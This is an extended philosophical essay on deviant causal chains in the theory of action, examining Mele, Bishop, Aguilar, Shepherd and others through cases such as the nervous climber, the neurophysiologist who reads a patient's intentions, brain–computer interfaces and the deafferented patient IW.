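The plan requirement excludes side effects from intentional action. In an example from Gilbert Harman, a sniper shoots a soldier, knowing that the noise will alert the enemy. Alerting the enemy isn't part of his plan, so he doesn't do it intentionally. Mele and Moser don't think he does it unintentionally either, since he does it knowingly, and they call such actions "nonintentional".

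The evidence requirement excludes the gunman whose missed shot startled the pigs, since his evidence pointed to a death by bullet. In Mele and Moser's own example, a supervisor at a concert hall wears gloves and, without looking, gives men blue slips from her left pocket and women red slips from her right. One of the slips in her left pocket is white litmus paper, which turns blue as soon as a man's bare hand touches it. The man who takes it ends up with a blue slip, as she planned, but she did not give him one intentionally.

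Control is the most contested requirement. In one example, Mike will win $20 if he rolls two dice and gets anything but a double six. He plans to avoid a double six, and he rolls a seven. His chance of success was 35 in 36, and everything went as his evidence suggested. Mele and Moser still deny that he intentionally rolled something other than a double six, because he had no control over which sides landed face up.

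Shepherd disagrees. He compares Mike with a basketball player who makes 92 per cent of his free throws. The player may do everything right and still miss, because the process that produces his shots sometimes misfires. If reliability is enough for the player, Shepherd sees no good reason to ask more of Mike. He also uses Joshua Gert's example of someone who sets off a device with a 92 per cent chance of killing its victim. If it works, she has killed intentionally, though she could do nothing to raise the odds. Shepherd admits that his verdict on Mike sounds odd, and most people will probably side with Mele and Moser. Perhaps that is because Mike adjusts nothing, while a good free-throw shooter adjusts his aim and effort to where the basket is.

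None of these examples is a case of basic deviance. To exclude the climber and the nervous philosopher, the definition has to rely on its requirements of an action and of guidance by a plan, but it explains neither notion. Shepherd objects that it takes action for granted. The definition also requires a person to "suitably" follow her plan and be "suitably" guided by it, so it seems to have inherited Davidson's problem of spelling out "in the right way".

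### The regress objection

Di Nucci points out that anyone who offers sufficient conditions for acting for a reason runs into deviant causal chains, as Davidson himself admitted. In a 2013 passage that Shepherd quotes, Di Nucci advises philosophers to "give up the fight" over such cases and look for an alternative to causal views. His objection amounts to a regress, in which each more detailed plan admits a new deviant case.

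A causal theorist who says that the climber let go by accident because his plan was too sketchy can't solve the problem by requiring a more detailed plan, because a spasm can produce any movement that a plan can describe. Suppose the climber must intend to let go by opening his fingers. Nervousness can open a man's fingers. The theorist can add that he must intend to open his right hand before his left, starting with the little finger, within two seconds, but by a wild coincidence nervousness can cause that too.

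The objection succeeds against any theorist who tries to exclude accidents by adding detail to the plan. Guidance, however, concerns what the hands would do if something changed during the movement. A spasm may happen to match even the most detailed plan, but the fingers would still keep opening if the climber changed his mind. A new deviant case would therefore need an accident that followed his intention through every change, and it is hard to see why that would count as an accident. The exception is a case in which another agent reads his intention and moves his fingers accordingly. That is a serious difficulty, but a separate one.

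This answer works only if we can explain guidance without presupposing that the agent guides. Shepherd appeals to reliability. Roughly, a plan causes behaviour non-deviantly if the agent does about as well as she normally would in similar circumstances, by a causal route that often leads to that degree of success. Davidson's climber doesn't meet this condition, because nervousness seldom produces just what a person intends.

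Shepherd tests the account on an angel balanced on the head of a pin. The devil has cursed the angel so that each of its intentions produces a random movement. The angel intends to fall, and since any movement will topple it, it falls. Shepherd accepts that nothing deviant has happened, and says that success is sometimes easy. But then a climber whose hands always gave way when he thought of dropping someone would also seem to pass, even though he, like Davidson's climber, loses his grip rather than letting go. His nerves reliably loosen his grip, but they do not respond to what he intends while it is loosening. To exclude him, a test has to vary his intention during the movement as well as the circumstances.

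Wayne Wu tries to fill the gap with psychology instead. An agent faces many possible targets and responses, and Wu holds that she is in control when her intention directs her attention so as to link one target to one response. Shepherd replies that this link could also come about deviantly. Wu requires the link to be "appropriate", but explaining that word raises the original question again. So the regress can arise for mechanisms as well as for plans, if the theorist names the mechanism without saying what it must be sensitive to.

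### An intention that unnerves at the last moment

Magill's *Actions, Intentions, and Awareness and Causal Deviancy* observes that the climber's intention unnerves him because he is aware of it. Thinking about what one is going to do and becoming nervous takes time, so an account of action could try to leave no time for this. On Dorothy Mitchell's account, actions result from concurrent intentions, which arise so shortly before the movement that the agent experiences them as accompanying it. Bishop objected that a concurrent intention could still make the agent move involuntarily "at the very last minute", in just the way she intended. He added that the agent might be able to tell, because she would lack her normal sense of controlling her body.

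Magill also objects that an intention that could not fail to produce the action would come too late to be a reason for acting, since there would be nothing left to decide. Mele's proximal intentions avoid this objection because they can fail to produce the action, as the example of the man who stays in bed shows. But this also leaves room for Bishop's last-minute accident, which Mele must rule out by something other than how quickly the action follows the intention.

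An intention can be present throughout a movement, and even sustain it, without making the movement an action. Suppose the philosopher is upset for exactly as long as he intends to knock over the glass, and his hand shakes for exactly as long as he is upset. If he gave up the intention, he would calm down at once and his hand would be still. Here his intention causes the shaking from beginning to end, but the shaking is still not an action.

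Mele's condition answers Bishop's objection mainly by requiring that the intention guide the movement. If the philosopher had intended to nudge the glass gently, or to push it to the right, his hand would have shaken in the same way. His intention affects whether his hand moves but not how it moves, whereas a guiding intention affects both.

This answer can still fail when the accident comes very late. Suppose that the woman with the soup is about to set the bowl down when the thought of her watching guests makes her hands jerk, and the bowl lands just where she meant it to. The jerk is over before she could correct anything. It seems sensible to say that she carried the bowl across the room but did not put it down. That verdict depends on what her hands would have done if she had intended to put the bowl somewhere else, so it can hold even when the jerk puts the bowl in the right place.

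Magill's own solution is that the immediate cause of an action must be something the agent is not directly aware of, and so cannot be unnerved by. He proposes a mechanism, which he calls the Will, that responds to the agent's intentions and judgments by making the agent's body do what they indicate. Past training and habit have shaped this mechanism. What makes it special is that it responds to what the agent intends. Being hidden from awareness can't be what sets it apart, because people are not directly aware of how nervousness loosens their fingers either.

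### What does the guiding?

An intention can correct the tilt of a soup bowl only if something takes in information about the tilt, compares it with the goal and sends out a changed command. Aguilar finds it highly implausible that a single mental state could do this, however many functions philosophers attribute to it. Mele had already assigned some of these tasks to separate "perceptual or quasi-perceptual monitors", and Brand wrote in 1984 that guidance "is not a unitary phenomenon".

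Aguilar asks where the guiding happens in Bishop's theory, which he considers the best developed of its kind. On that theory, an intention works as part of a control mechanism that the motor system sets up for the occasion, and information about the movement returns to the mechanism. Aguilar says that if the mechanism does the guiding, we can ask which part of it receives and processes the information, and then ask the same about that part. Bishop could instead say that the information goes to the agent's "central mental processes", but he does not explain what these are. Aguilar suspects that they amount to an agent inside the agent, whose control nobody can analyse further, which is what Bishop wanted to avoid.

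The threat of an endless series of parts seems exaggerated. In an old-fashioned thermostat, a metal strip registers the temperature by bending as the room warms, and switches off the heating by breaking a circuit. Nothing inside the strip has to do the same job again. It is harder to say which control mechanisms are the agent's own, because the mechanism that widens her pupils also registers a condition and corrects for it. Frankfurt left the same question open.

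Aguilar's other worry is about what a guiding intention represents. If the woman's intention is just to carry the soup to the table, it fits thousands of different walks and seems too vague to pick out the finely adjusted one she makes. If it specifies every step and every angle of the bowl, each correction departs from it, so it seems too rigid to allow guidance. Aguilar still thinks that the rivals of causal theories are worse off, because without some causal mechanism it is "utterly mysterious" how anybody could guide anything.

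### Three levels of intention

Elisabeth Pacherie's model of action offers a way out of Aguilar's dilemma, because it gives intentions at different levels different contents. *Intentions* (Mylopoulos and Pacherie 2019) sets out and updates the model, which adds motor intentions to distal and proximal ones. All three levels control the action while it is under way.

A distal intention keeps the action in line with the agent's reasons. If a guest mentions a shellfish allergy while the woman is bringing the soup, her distal intention to give her guests a good dinner no longer supports serving it to him. In Pacherie's model the distal intention stays active during the action, whereas in many earlier theories the proximal intention has replaced it by this point. The proximal intention ties the plan to the particular things the woman can see, such as the bowl and the table, and tracks the situation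 as she crosses the room. The motor intention represents an immediate goal and the movements that will achieve it, in a form the motor system can use directly. It makes fast, mostly automatic adjustments, such as the small turns of the wrist that keep the soup level.

Motor intentions vary with the purposes they serve. For example, people grasp a cup differently depending on whether they want to drink from it or turn it upside down. So the general intention can stay the same, and identify what the woman is doing, while the detail below it changes from moment to moment. This answers much of Aguilar's worry about content, but it doesn't explain how the levels stay coordinated. A person can express the general intention in words and reason with it, but she can't do this with the settings of her wrist.

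Mylopoulos and Pacherie also use the model to explain deviance. In an example borrowed from Davis (1994), John intends to kneel to propose marriage. When he reaches his beloved, emotion makes him weak and he sinks to his knees. They suggest that in many cases like this the chain from intention to movement includes no motor intention. The same seems true of the climber, whose grip gives way without any motor intention to open his hand.

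A missing motor intention can't be the whole explanation. A pianist might intend to begin a piece, panic at the thought of it, and in her panic play the opening bars because her fingers have rehearsed them so often. Her movements come from a practised motor routine and match what she intended, but her panic selected them, rather than her intention. The explanation must therefore also require the motor intention to come from the proximal one. Mylopoulos and Pacherie write that the intention must cause behaviour by way of "appropriate" motor intentions. They give the word some content, because in their model the proximal intention limits which motor intentions the agent forms and what they represent.

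Brozzo objected in 2017 that motor intentions are not really intentions, since people have little conscious access to them and do not integrate them with their beliefs. Mylopoulos and Pacherie grant that their use of "intention" departs from tradition, but reply that the higher levels constrain motor intentions and that monitoring at all three levels catches most discrepancies, so the system as a whole remains consistent.

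One could instead hold that intentions only specify what to do and how, and keep the person doing it, while control mechanisms that are not intentions make the fine adjustments. This would fit the experiment in which people corrected a line they were drawing without noticing that it had been bent. They intended to reach the target, and their motor systems worked out the corrections. Mele would also have to claim less, because an intention could guide a movement without computing the adjustments, provided that it set the goal towards which the mechanisms adjust. Similarly, a shipowner who chooses the port, and can change it during the voyage, determines where the ship goes without steering it.

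### Does every intentional action need a proximal intention?

If an intention to act now is what separates actions from accidents, people must have a great many such intentions, and critics of Mele's view doubt that they do. Brozzo argues that we don't need a separate kind of intention for acting now. If I intend to raise my arm in ten minutes, the same intention can move me to raise it when I realise that ten minutes have passed. My desire to keep a 3 o'clock appointment doesn't have to be replaced by a special "desire in action" at 3 o'clock, and Brozzo sees no reason to treat intentions differently. Brozzo also points out that intentions for the present can involve some planning. For example, a swimmer crossing the Channel by breaststroke may tire sooner than she expected and reconsider her technique on the way.

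This is a good reason not to distinguish two kinds of intention where there may be one that lasts. But it barely affects Mele's condition, since Brozzo agrees that an intention starts the action and sustains it until it is complete. The condition requires an intention to be doing this now, regardless of when the agent formed it.

The condition also does not require a separate intention for each thing a person does on purpose. In Mele's example, Alice takes each step intentionally while mowing her lawn, but she need not intend each particular step, because her intention to mow can produce a series of routine steps. Philosophers call this the Single Phenomenon View, which holds that a person who does something intentionally must have some relevant intention, but not necessarily an intention to do that very thing.

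Some philosophers think even this condition is too demanding. Ann Bumpus (2001) argued that intentions go with planning and reasoning about means, and that much of what people do on the spur of the moment involves neither. She accepts that proximal intentions exist. For example, a man who has meant all week to watch a programme on Sunday will, on Sunday night, intend to turn on the television now. But she thinks spontaneous actions happen without any such intention. George Botterill (2010) doubted that ordinary thinking about the mind has any clear place for proximal intentions.

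Marcela Herdova drew on experiments in which neuroscientists ask people to repeatedly flex a wrist whenever they like, or press either of two buttons. In 2016 she argued that whatever state triggers each flex is too unlike clear cases of proximal intention to count as one. That argument did not contradict the Single Phenomenon View, because the participants may still intend to follow the instructions. In 2018 she suggested the stronger conclusion that some intentional actions are not caused by intentions.

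In "On Snubbing Proximal Intentions" (2019), Mele rebutted the arguments of Bumpus and Herdova, and held that whether a proximal intention is at work in every intentional action is partly a question for neuroscience. That concession implies that nobody can establish the condition just by reflecting on what "intentional" means.

Mele, Nadelhoffer and Khoudary then examined what people ordinarily say about spontaneous actions. They gave short stories to 213 people recruited online, and kept the answers of the 197 who passed their attention checks. Participants rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). In one story Beth slams on her brakes to avoid a dog, and her lunch falls off the seat. In another, Carlos, who is taking part in an experiment of the kind Herdova discussed, presses whichever button he feels like pressing, and in doing so produces a certain brain wave.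 The average ratings were:

| What the person did | "Intended to do that" | "Did it intentionally" |
|---|---|---|
| Beth slammed on her brakes | 5.94 | 6.32 |
| Beth made her lunch fall | 1.50 | 1.60 |
| Carlos pressed the orange button | 6.27 | 6.28 |
| Carlos produced the brain wave | 2.08 | 2.18 |

The same pattern held in all eight stories they report. When most participants thought that someone had done something intentionally, they also thought that the person had intended to do it. This counts against Botterill and anyone else who thinks that the ordinary concept of intention excludes spontaneous actions. It is weaker evidence about what caused the actions. Saying that Carlos intended to press the button may be another way of saying that he pressed it on purpose, and participants who saw both statements together had some reason to answer them alike.

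Herdova (2024), in *On why proximal intentions need to remain snubbed*, replies to Mele that intentions, including proximal ones, have many functions besides triggering actions, and that other states can trigger at least some kinds of intentional action. On this view, triggering a movement is not enough to make a state an intention. That seems right, since a sudden fright can also trigger a movement. But Mele's condition also requires the intention to sustain and guide the action, so showing that something else triggered an action does not show that an intention played no part in it.

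Absent-minded actions are harder for Mele to explain. Magill describes a man who feels cramp coming on in his knee and decides to step up and down on the bottom stair. He becomes absorbed in a problem and finds himself halfway up the staircase. Something was guiding his well-coordinated legs, but he had not intended to go upstairs. Magill says that the man climbed the stairs intentionally, because he had an intention in acting, though no prior one. It would be at least as natural to say that he went up by mistake. If so, he acted, but not intentionally, and Mele would have to say either that an intention the man had not noticed was guiding him or that habit can also guide an action.

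Whether Beth's case is a counterexample to Mele's condition depends on what counts as an intention. Suppose the state that made her brake would have kept her foot down while the dog was in the road and made her ease off as soon as it jumped clear. That state would have started, sustained and guided her braking, and it would explain why she differs from a driver whose leg jerks onto the pedal in fright. If Herdova is right that it is not an intention, because Beth had no time to settle on anything, then Mele is wrong to say that every intentional action needs one. But his explanation of the difference between the two drivers would still hold, with a wider range of mental states starting, sustaining and guiding action.

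## Bishop's condition: feedback that returns to the agent

If somebody else reads the climber's intention and moves the climber's fingers to match, the fingers will close again when the climber changes his mind, yet he does not seem to be the one moving them. John Bishop's *Natural Agency* (1989) makes the success of the causal theory depend on cases like this. Bishop wants to show that agency fits into the natural world by analysing action as events causing other events. To deal with accidents like the one with the pigs, he requires events to match the agent's plan. For the agent's own movements, he combines a sensitivity condition with a feedback condition, and he calls the result the "Final Breakthrough".

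### Sensitivity

On Bishop's account, an agent controls a movement only if different intentions would have led her to move in correspondingly different ways. If she intends to raise her arm 30 cm and does so, then had she intended to raise it 20 cm, it should have risen about 20 cm. The nervous climber and the philosopher whose shaking hand knocks over the glass both fail this test. In the definition Shepherd quotes, Bishop requires a match only "over a sufficiently wide range of differences", so the agent need not be able to carry out every intention she might have had.

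Some abilities can hardly be varied. Erasmus Mayr imagines two people who intend to wiggle their ears. One can do it, but only in a single way, with no control over speed or direction. The other cannot do it, but this time his intention makes his ears wiggle by a fluke. In both cases the ears would have stayed still without the intention, and varying the details of the intention would have made no difference. So the two cases do not differ in sensitivity. Shepherd replies that the second person could not repeat his success. That seems right, but it depends on what would happen on other occasions, not on what he might have intended on this one.

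Shepherd says he differs from Bishop here. Bishop varies the intention, while Shepherd holds the agent's plan fixed and varies the circumstances. Shepherd imagines an agent who could carry out her plan in many circumstances, but could not carry out any slightly altered version of it. He thinks she can still exercise control, as long as she doesn't change the plan. A traveller who has learnt one sentence of Hungarian by heart might be like this. She can say it on a noisy platform or with a cold but could not change a word, and she surely says it on purpose. Shepherd grants that agents would be in trouble if they usually lacked the sensitivity that Bishop describes. His own test also requires some of it, to exclude the climber whose hands reliably give way.

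### Two ways of helping a patient

Bishop thinks sensitivity is not enough, because another person can supply it. He compares two patients who each move with the help of a neurophysiologist.

Surgeons have replaced a patient's diseased nerve with an artificial one, which snaps. Her neurophysiologist holds the two ends together until somebody can solder them. When she intends to raise her arm, her brain sends a command along the nerve, across the join he is holding, and on to her muscles. As the arm rises, signals about its position travel back to her brain, which compares them with what she intended and adjusts the next command.

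Signals from the other patient's brain can no longer reach her arm. Her neurophysiologist (the "reader") reads her intentions from a control panel and stimulates her nerves to produce exactly the movements she intends. When he sees that she intends to raise her arm, he decides to bring the movement about and sends the impulses. Information about the arm's position goes to him, and he compares it with her intention and adjusts the stimulation.

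Both chains are sensitive, since in either case an intention to raise the arm by 20 cm would have raised it by that much. Bishop judges that the holder's patient raises her arm, with some help, and that the reader's patient does not. Buckareff (2025), in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, reports wide agreement about cases like the reader's, though philosophers disagree about whether every chain through another agent (a "heteromesial" chain, in Bishop's term) has the same effect.

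Christopher Peacocke, who devised the original version of the reader's case in 1979, excluded it by requiring that agents originate their own actions. On his view, the chain from an agent's intention to her movement must not run through another person's intentions. This rule gives the expected answer about the reader, but it also implies that the holder's patient does not act, because the holder keeps the nerve together on purpose. Myles Brand accepted that all such chains undermine agency. Aguilar objects in *Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance* that a causal theorist cannot simply stipulate this. Since the theory allows nerves and wires as links in the chain, the theorist must explain what is wrong with a link that consists of somebody's action.

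Bishop's explanation starts from the idea that in the reader's case it is "wholly up to the neurophysiologist to decide how my body is to move". This remains true even if the neurophysiologist adopts a policy of matching the patient's intentions, since he could give the policy up. But a causal theorist cannot end the explanation there, because "up to" already means that somebody is in control. Bishop therefore looked for a difference in how the signals travel.

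### The feedback clause

Bishop's full analysis, which *Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance* quotes, concerns basic actions, those that a person performs without doing something else in order to perform them. In plain words, a person performs such an action intentionally if and only if:

- she has an intention to do it;
- the intention causes her body to behave in the way that the action involves;
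- the mechanism leading from the intention to the behaviour is sensitive;
- if that mechanism involves feedback, the signal goes back to her "central mental processes if to anyone's".

Bishop grants that the reader and the equipment together form a self-correcting system that matches the patient's intention. He denies that this means she controls her movements, because the information about her limbs never reaches her own central processes, whereas with the holder it does.

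The wording of the last condition matters for the objections that follow. Bishop requires only that if anybody's mind receives the feedback, the agent's does. This is weaker than the natural summary, that feedback must go to the agent *rather than* to the helper.

| Whose mind receives the feedback | Bishop's wording | "The agent rather than the helper" |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | met | met |
| The agent's only | met | met |
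| The helper's only | not met | not met |
| Both | met | not met |

The "nobody" row also shows that Bishop does not require every action to involve feedback. A movement completed without feedback can still be an intentional action, as long as the mechanism behind it is sensitive.

### A holder who has to adjust his grip

In an admiring review of Bishop's book, David-Hillel Ruben thought a small change to the holder's case refutes the condition. Suppose the way the holder must grip the nerve depends on how the patient is moving, so he has to watch her arm as it rises and keep adjusting his grip. He now receives information about the position of her arm, just as the reader does. But he is still only holding a nerve together, and she still seems to be raising her arm.

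Ruben supports this with a comparison. If the people with the soldering iron had joined the nerve with a small device that contained its own feedback mechanism, nobody would conclude that the patient had stopped acting. The adjusting holder does by hand what the device would have done automatically, so the patient should still count as acting when the holder does it.

A defender of Bishop can appeal to the wording of the condition. The soldered device has no mental processes, so feedback that goes only to it reaches nobody's mind, and the condition is met. The condition is also met if both the adjusting holder and the patient receive the feedback. But Ruben also allows for the signals to go to the holder *instead of* the patient, and in that case Bishop's condition does imply that she isn't acting.

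To deal with that version, the defender can ask what the feedback is used to correct. The adjusting holder compares his grip with the grip that makes a good connection, while the reader compares the arm with the patient's intention. If somebody knocks the arm 4 cm off course, the reader will bring it back, but the adjusting holder will at most change his grip, and the arm will stay off course unless the patient's brain corrects it. Bishop could therefore restrict his condition to feedback that brings the movement closer to what the patient intends. In Ruben's case only the patient could be receiving that kind of feedback, so the condition would no longer count against her. Bishop did not write this restriction into his analysis, but it fits his reason for having the condition.

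Another defence does not rely on feedback. Rowland Stout, whom Buckareff follows here, asks whose intention takes precedence in producing the movement. If the reader had wanted the patient's arm to go sideways, it would have gone sideways. The adjusting holder can stop the movement by dropping the nerve, but no way of gripping it would send the arm somewhere else. The test must exclude influence that works through the agent's own intention. A robber who shouts "Hands up!" also determines how my arms move, and I would have lain down if he had told me to, yet I raise my arms intentionally. The reader's influence, by contrast, comes in after the patient has formed her intention. With that restriction, Stout's idea separates the reader from the holder whether or not anybody receives feedback. Feedback may therefore be good evidence that somebody else controls a movement without being what gives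 him control.

### Feedback passed on, and false feedback

In Aguilar's version of the case, the reader keeps his role but also passes on to the patient's brain whatever he learns about the position of her arm. Bishop cannot easily rule this out, because he accepts that the holder can carry signals from brain to arm, and presumably a person could also carry them the other way. The patient and the reader both now receive the feedback, so Bishop's condition is met, but the patient seems no more to be raising her arm than before. Aguilar adds that if we treat agents as systems of interacting parts, there is no obvious reason not to treat the patient and the reader as a single larger system.

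If the reader makes all the corrections and the patient merely learns where her arm is, cutting off her information would not change the movement, so a defender of Bishop's condition can reasonably require the returning signal to affect the next command. But suppose her brain works out each correction and the reader carries it out. She then influences the movement from moment to moment, though Bishop would presumably say that she controls it only indirectly, like a passenger who tells the driver when to turn. The passenger can see the road as well as the driver can, so Bishop's condition doesn't explain why the passenger isn't driving. Aguilar therefore seems right that the route of the feedback is not enough.

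His other objection is about false feedback. Mirrors and fake images give a patient visual information that she uses to try to control her movements. The information reaches her central processes, so she meets Bishop's conditions, but her body moves as she intends only by luck. Aguilar compares this with an experiment by Nielsen (1963), in which people saw somebody else's hand moving exactly as their own did and believed it was their own. Bishop could require the information to come from the movement itself. Even then it could arrive by a fluke, for instance if a damaged nerve happened to signal the right position for the wrong reason, and the problem of deviant chains would return on the path back to the brain.

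Aguilar appeals instead to the reliability of the mechanisms that let an agent perform the types of action in her repertoire. He calls a mechanism reliable to the extent that it tends to satisfy its goal. Shepherd reports that Scott Sehon, a critic of causal theories, accuses this notion of bringing purposes into a supposedly causal account, and argues that Sehon has misread it. Reliability rules out Davidson's climber, but it is less help in excluding the reader, who may be more dependable than a healthy arm. To exclude him, Aguilar would have to explain why the reader isn't one of the patient's own mechanisms.

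### When a machine reads the intention

Brain–computer interfaces, which people already use, record activity in a person's brain and translate it into commands for a computer, which is roughly what the reader does for his patient. Unlike the patient, though, a user who watches a cursor and corrects its path meets Bishop's condition, because the machine has no mental processes that could receive the feedback instead of the user's. That is a welcome result because, as Yashin (2025) points out in *Causal Deviance in Brain–Computer Interfaces (BCIs)*, such a device may be the only way for some paralysed people to act on the world.

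Yashin argues that skilled users can move a cursor or a robotic arm as a basic action, as directly as other people raise a hand. A woman with 96 tiny electrodes in her motor cortex said that she controlled a robotic arm "automatically", and the first user of a Neuralink implant said he simply thought about where he wanted the cursor to go. Yashin notes that these are only the users' own reports. The reports matter because a user who first had to perform some mental exercise, such as imagining a hand movement, would already have acted by doing so. Any malfunction after that would be like the case of the pigs rather than the case of the climber.

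He then describes a user who wants to move a picture into a folder. She looks at the picture, and the interface can either select it for moving or delete it, depending on her brain activity. Three things might happen:

- The interface is about to miss her intention to select the picture, but she happens to blink. The blink disturbs the recording, and because of the disturbance the interface selects the picture.
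- There is no blink. The software makes an error that would have made it miss her intention, but a second error cancels the first.
- The interface itself works perfectly, but its designer has added a module that sometimes swaps the two commands. This time the module tries to swap them and fails, so the right command goes through.

The user couldn't tell these cases apart. In Yashin's view, the blink and the cancelled error are deviant, but with the faulty module she simply acts. He concludes that judging such cases requires deciding where the system that lets her act begins and ends. The software belongs to that system, and the added module interferes with it from outside. The question hardly comes up for ordinary movements, because the body has clear boundaries.

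Yashin rejects sensitivity for these cases because the commands are all-or-nothing, so a slight change in the user's intention would not change the result. He rejects sustained causation because the interface classifies a short stretch of brain activity, which leaves the intention no time to guide anything. He prefers accounts based on reliability, such as Shepherd's or Aguilar's.

Sensitivity may do better than he allows. The interface has two commands, so we can ask what would have happened if the user had intended to delete the picture. If she had blinked at the same moment, the disturbance might well have made the interface select it anyway, whereas the faulty module would have let either command through unchanged. This test would give Yashin's verdicts without requiring us to decide where the system's boundaries lie. It would not cover every case. Some errors might have made whichever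 command she intended succeed, though then it is less clear that anything has gone wrong with her control. An interface with only one command would be in the same position as the ears that can wiggle in only one way. Feedback settles none of these cases, because the user sees the result only after the picture has been selected.

### Manipulating a decision

Bishop's cases concern bodily movements. Buckareff applies them to decisions, in reply to Derk Pereboom's argument that we are not free or morally responsible if earlier causes beyond our control settle everything we do. Pereboom uses four stories about Professor Plum, who kills Ms. White for selfish reasons. In the first, neuroscientists press a button that makes Plum's reasoning more selfish, ensuring that he will decide to kill her. In the second, they create him and program him to reason selfishly much of the time. In the third, a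 strict upbringing makes him reason this way. In the fourth, Plum is an ordinary person in a world where earlier causes determine everything. Pereboom argues that Plum is not responsible in the first story, that no story differs relevantly from the next, and that Plum is therefore not responsible in the fourth either.

Buckareff says the cases differ in a relevant way from the start, because the manipulated Plum does not decide anything. Peacocke's patient intends to move, and the neurophysiologist takes over the process that should have carried out that intention. Similarly, Plum intends to make up his mind, and the neuroscientists take over the process of making it up. Any feedback goes to them, so they guide the process. In the last story no one takes over, and Buckareff counts Plum's decision as his own even though earlier causes determined it.

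One might object that the parallel is loose, because Peacocke's neurophysiologist wants what his patient wants, while Plum has not yet settled on killing anybody. Buckareff answers with the case of Maria, who intends to give money to Oxfam. A neuroscientist intends that she give to some famine charity and intervenes to make sure she does. Their intentions differ, but the causal chain still runs through the neuroscientist's intention. Buckareff also considers an implant that replaces damaged tissue in Plum's brain and enables him to make decisions. The implant does not undermine Plum's agency, because it has no goals of its own and works as a part of him. Buckareff allows that even neuroscientists could play this role if they had pledged always to help Plum achieve what he wants, and that they would then share responsibility for the killing.

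I doubt, however, that the feedback in Pereboom's story returns to the neuroscientists. They press the button just before Plum starts to deliberate. After that they need no information about his deliberation, and Plum weighs the reasons himself, though with a bias they have given him. In Buckareff's retelling, they intervene after Plum has begun, which brings the story closer to the reader's case. Pereboom thinks that Plum's agency survives. He compares the manipulation to learning that one's team has lost, which can make a person more selfish for a while without stopping him from making decisions. Buckareff replies that nobody is using the bad news to guarantee a particular decision. That is true, but a friend could tell me the score to make me selfish and so guarantee a particular decision. Even if she knew me well enough to be sure of the result, I would still be the one deciding.

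Buckareff also says that a device can make a chain deviant if it carries out its designer's intentions. Pereboom had already imagined a machine that comes into existence by chance and affects Plum just as the neuroscientists do. That machine has no designer, so Buckareff's explanation by proxy does not apply to it. Buckareff could still appeal to his more general claim that foreign causal powers have entered the process. But a brain tumour that made Plum selfish would be foreign in much the same way, and most people would say that a man with such a tumour still makes decisions, even if they disagree about how much to blame him.

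## Actions that finish before feedback arrives

Bishop allows for actions that involve no feedback, as he must, because people do many things too quickly for their senses to guide them. When a reader's eyes jump to the start of the next line, a typist strikes a key, or a darts player releases a dart, the movement is over before the person can see or feel how it went. Physiologists call such movements ballistic because, like bullets, they cannot be steered once they have started. If the climber's slipping grip is not an action because nothing in him would correct it, it is not obvious why a keystroke is one.

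### Movements against the clock

Saccades, the quick jumps the eyes make from one point to another, last roughly 20 milliseconds plus 2 more for each degree the eyes turn. A jump of 10 degrees, about the width of a fist at arm's length, therefore takes about 40 milliseconds. A typist typing 100 words a minute, at five characters to the word, starts a new keystroke every 120 milliseconds. A dart is in the air for a few tenths of a second.

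Visual feedback takes at least 100 milliseconds, and often nearer 150, to alter the course of a moving hand. Feedback from the muscles and joints acts sooner. A sudden stretch of an arm muscle triggers a reflex within about 50 milliseconds, but a response that takes account of what the person is trying to do usually takes 50 to 100.

Dividing a movement's duration by the feedback delay gives a rough limit on how many corrections it can contain. A reach across a table takes half a second or more, which is long enough for about three visual corrections. A saccade is too short for any, so an error present at the start remains when the eyes land.

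### Correcting a reach without noticing

Even when there is time for correction, the person may be unaware of it. In one well-known kind of experiment, a person has to look at and touch a light that appears off to one side. Her eyes move first, and the equipment shifts the light while they are in mid-jump, or saccade. People see displacements very poorly during a saccade and usually miss a shift of up to 15 per cent of the distance to the target, or 6 cm for a light 40 cm away. The light shifts at about the moment the hand starts to move, so the brain has prepared the reach for the wrong place.

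Saunders and Knill (2003), reviewing experiments of this kind from 1983 to 1992, report that people compensate smoothly and accurately although they are unaware that anything has changed. Their hands curve towards the new position without stopping and restarting. These results support the view that even the early part of a reach is "not entirely ballistic", though Saunders and Knill warn that other explanations are possible.

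People make such corrections when they cannot see their hand, and researchers have found them even in a person with no sense of limb position. In these experiments, people receive new information about the target but little or no sensory feedback about the hand. This is a difficulty for the view that guidance is feedback about the movement. The brain must have some way to track the hand's position that doesn't always depend on the senses.

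### A man who cannot feel his wrist

A man known to researchers as IW lost all sense of touch and limb position from the neck down at 19, after a viral infection. The nerves that move his muscles still work, but at first he could not control his movements. He spent years teaching himself to do so by watching his limbs and thinking about them.

*Control of wrist movement in deafferented man* (Miall, Haggard and Cole, 2017) describes how accurately IW, the deafferented man, could move his wrist without seeing it. He held a lightweight handle that turned with his wrist, while a board and drapes hid his arm. An experimenter slowly turned the handle to a random angle, so that IW did not know how his wrist was bent, and then asked him to move it to a light 25 degrees to one side of the centre or the other. He missed by 5.14 degrees on average. A separate study found an average error of 4.8 degrees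 in people with normal limb sense doing a very similar task. IW felt that he had managed the task but could not explain how.

In the recordings, his wrist moved first to a central position on many trials, and then to the target. He may have learned a pattern of muscle tension that would bring his wrist to the center from any starting position, and from there he could make a movement of the right size. When the experimenters told him to reach the target in a single movement, his average error rose to 8.58 degrees and the spread of his errors nearly tripled.

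Miall and colleagues distinguish two ways in which the brain might produce a movement like this. It could command a change of a certain size, say 20 degrees to the left, in which case a wrist that starts 5 degrees off will finish 5 degrees off. Or it could set the muscles on each side of the joint to the tensions that hold the joint at the target angle. Muscles behave somewhat like springs, so the joint will settle at that angle wherever it started. IW seems to have been able to reach three positions in the second way, with the wrist bent, extended or central, and to have reached others by commanding a change.

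Because the brain sets the muscle tensions, an arm can pass the perturbation test even when the agent cannot feel the push. In an earlier study, Polit and Bizzi pushed the arms of monkeys that had lost their limb sense, and the arms still ended up at the target. The arms returned for much the same reason that a marble rolls back to the bottom of a bowl, and the marble seemed a poor candidate for guidance. But the monkey's brain chose the tensions that determined where the arm settled, and with a different goal it would have chosen different ones.

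IW's results are not typical of people who have lost their limb sense. *The Propagation of Movement Variability in Time* reports that such patients' movements usually become slower, more variable and less well coordinated. *The contributions of vision and haptics to reaching and grasping* describes GO, a patient studied in 1982. He could tap his fingers, trace shapes in the air and press with his thumb at different strengths, but after about 30 seconds without sight or touch he could no longer do any of it. IW's accuracy was also limited. When he moved back and forth between two lights 30, 45 and 60 degrees apart, his movements averaged 46, 44 and 80 degrees.

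Still, he was moving his wrist on purpose, without any information about where it was as it moved. So feedback from the moving limb is not necessary for intentional action. His wrist movements matched his intentions, roughly in some tasks and closely in others.

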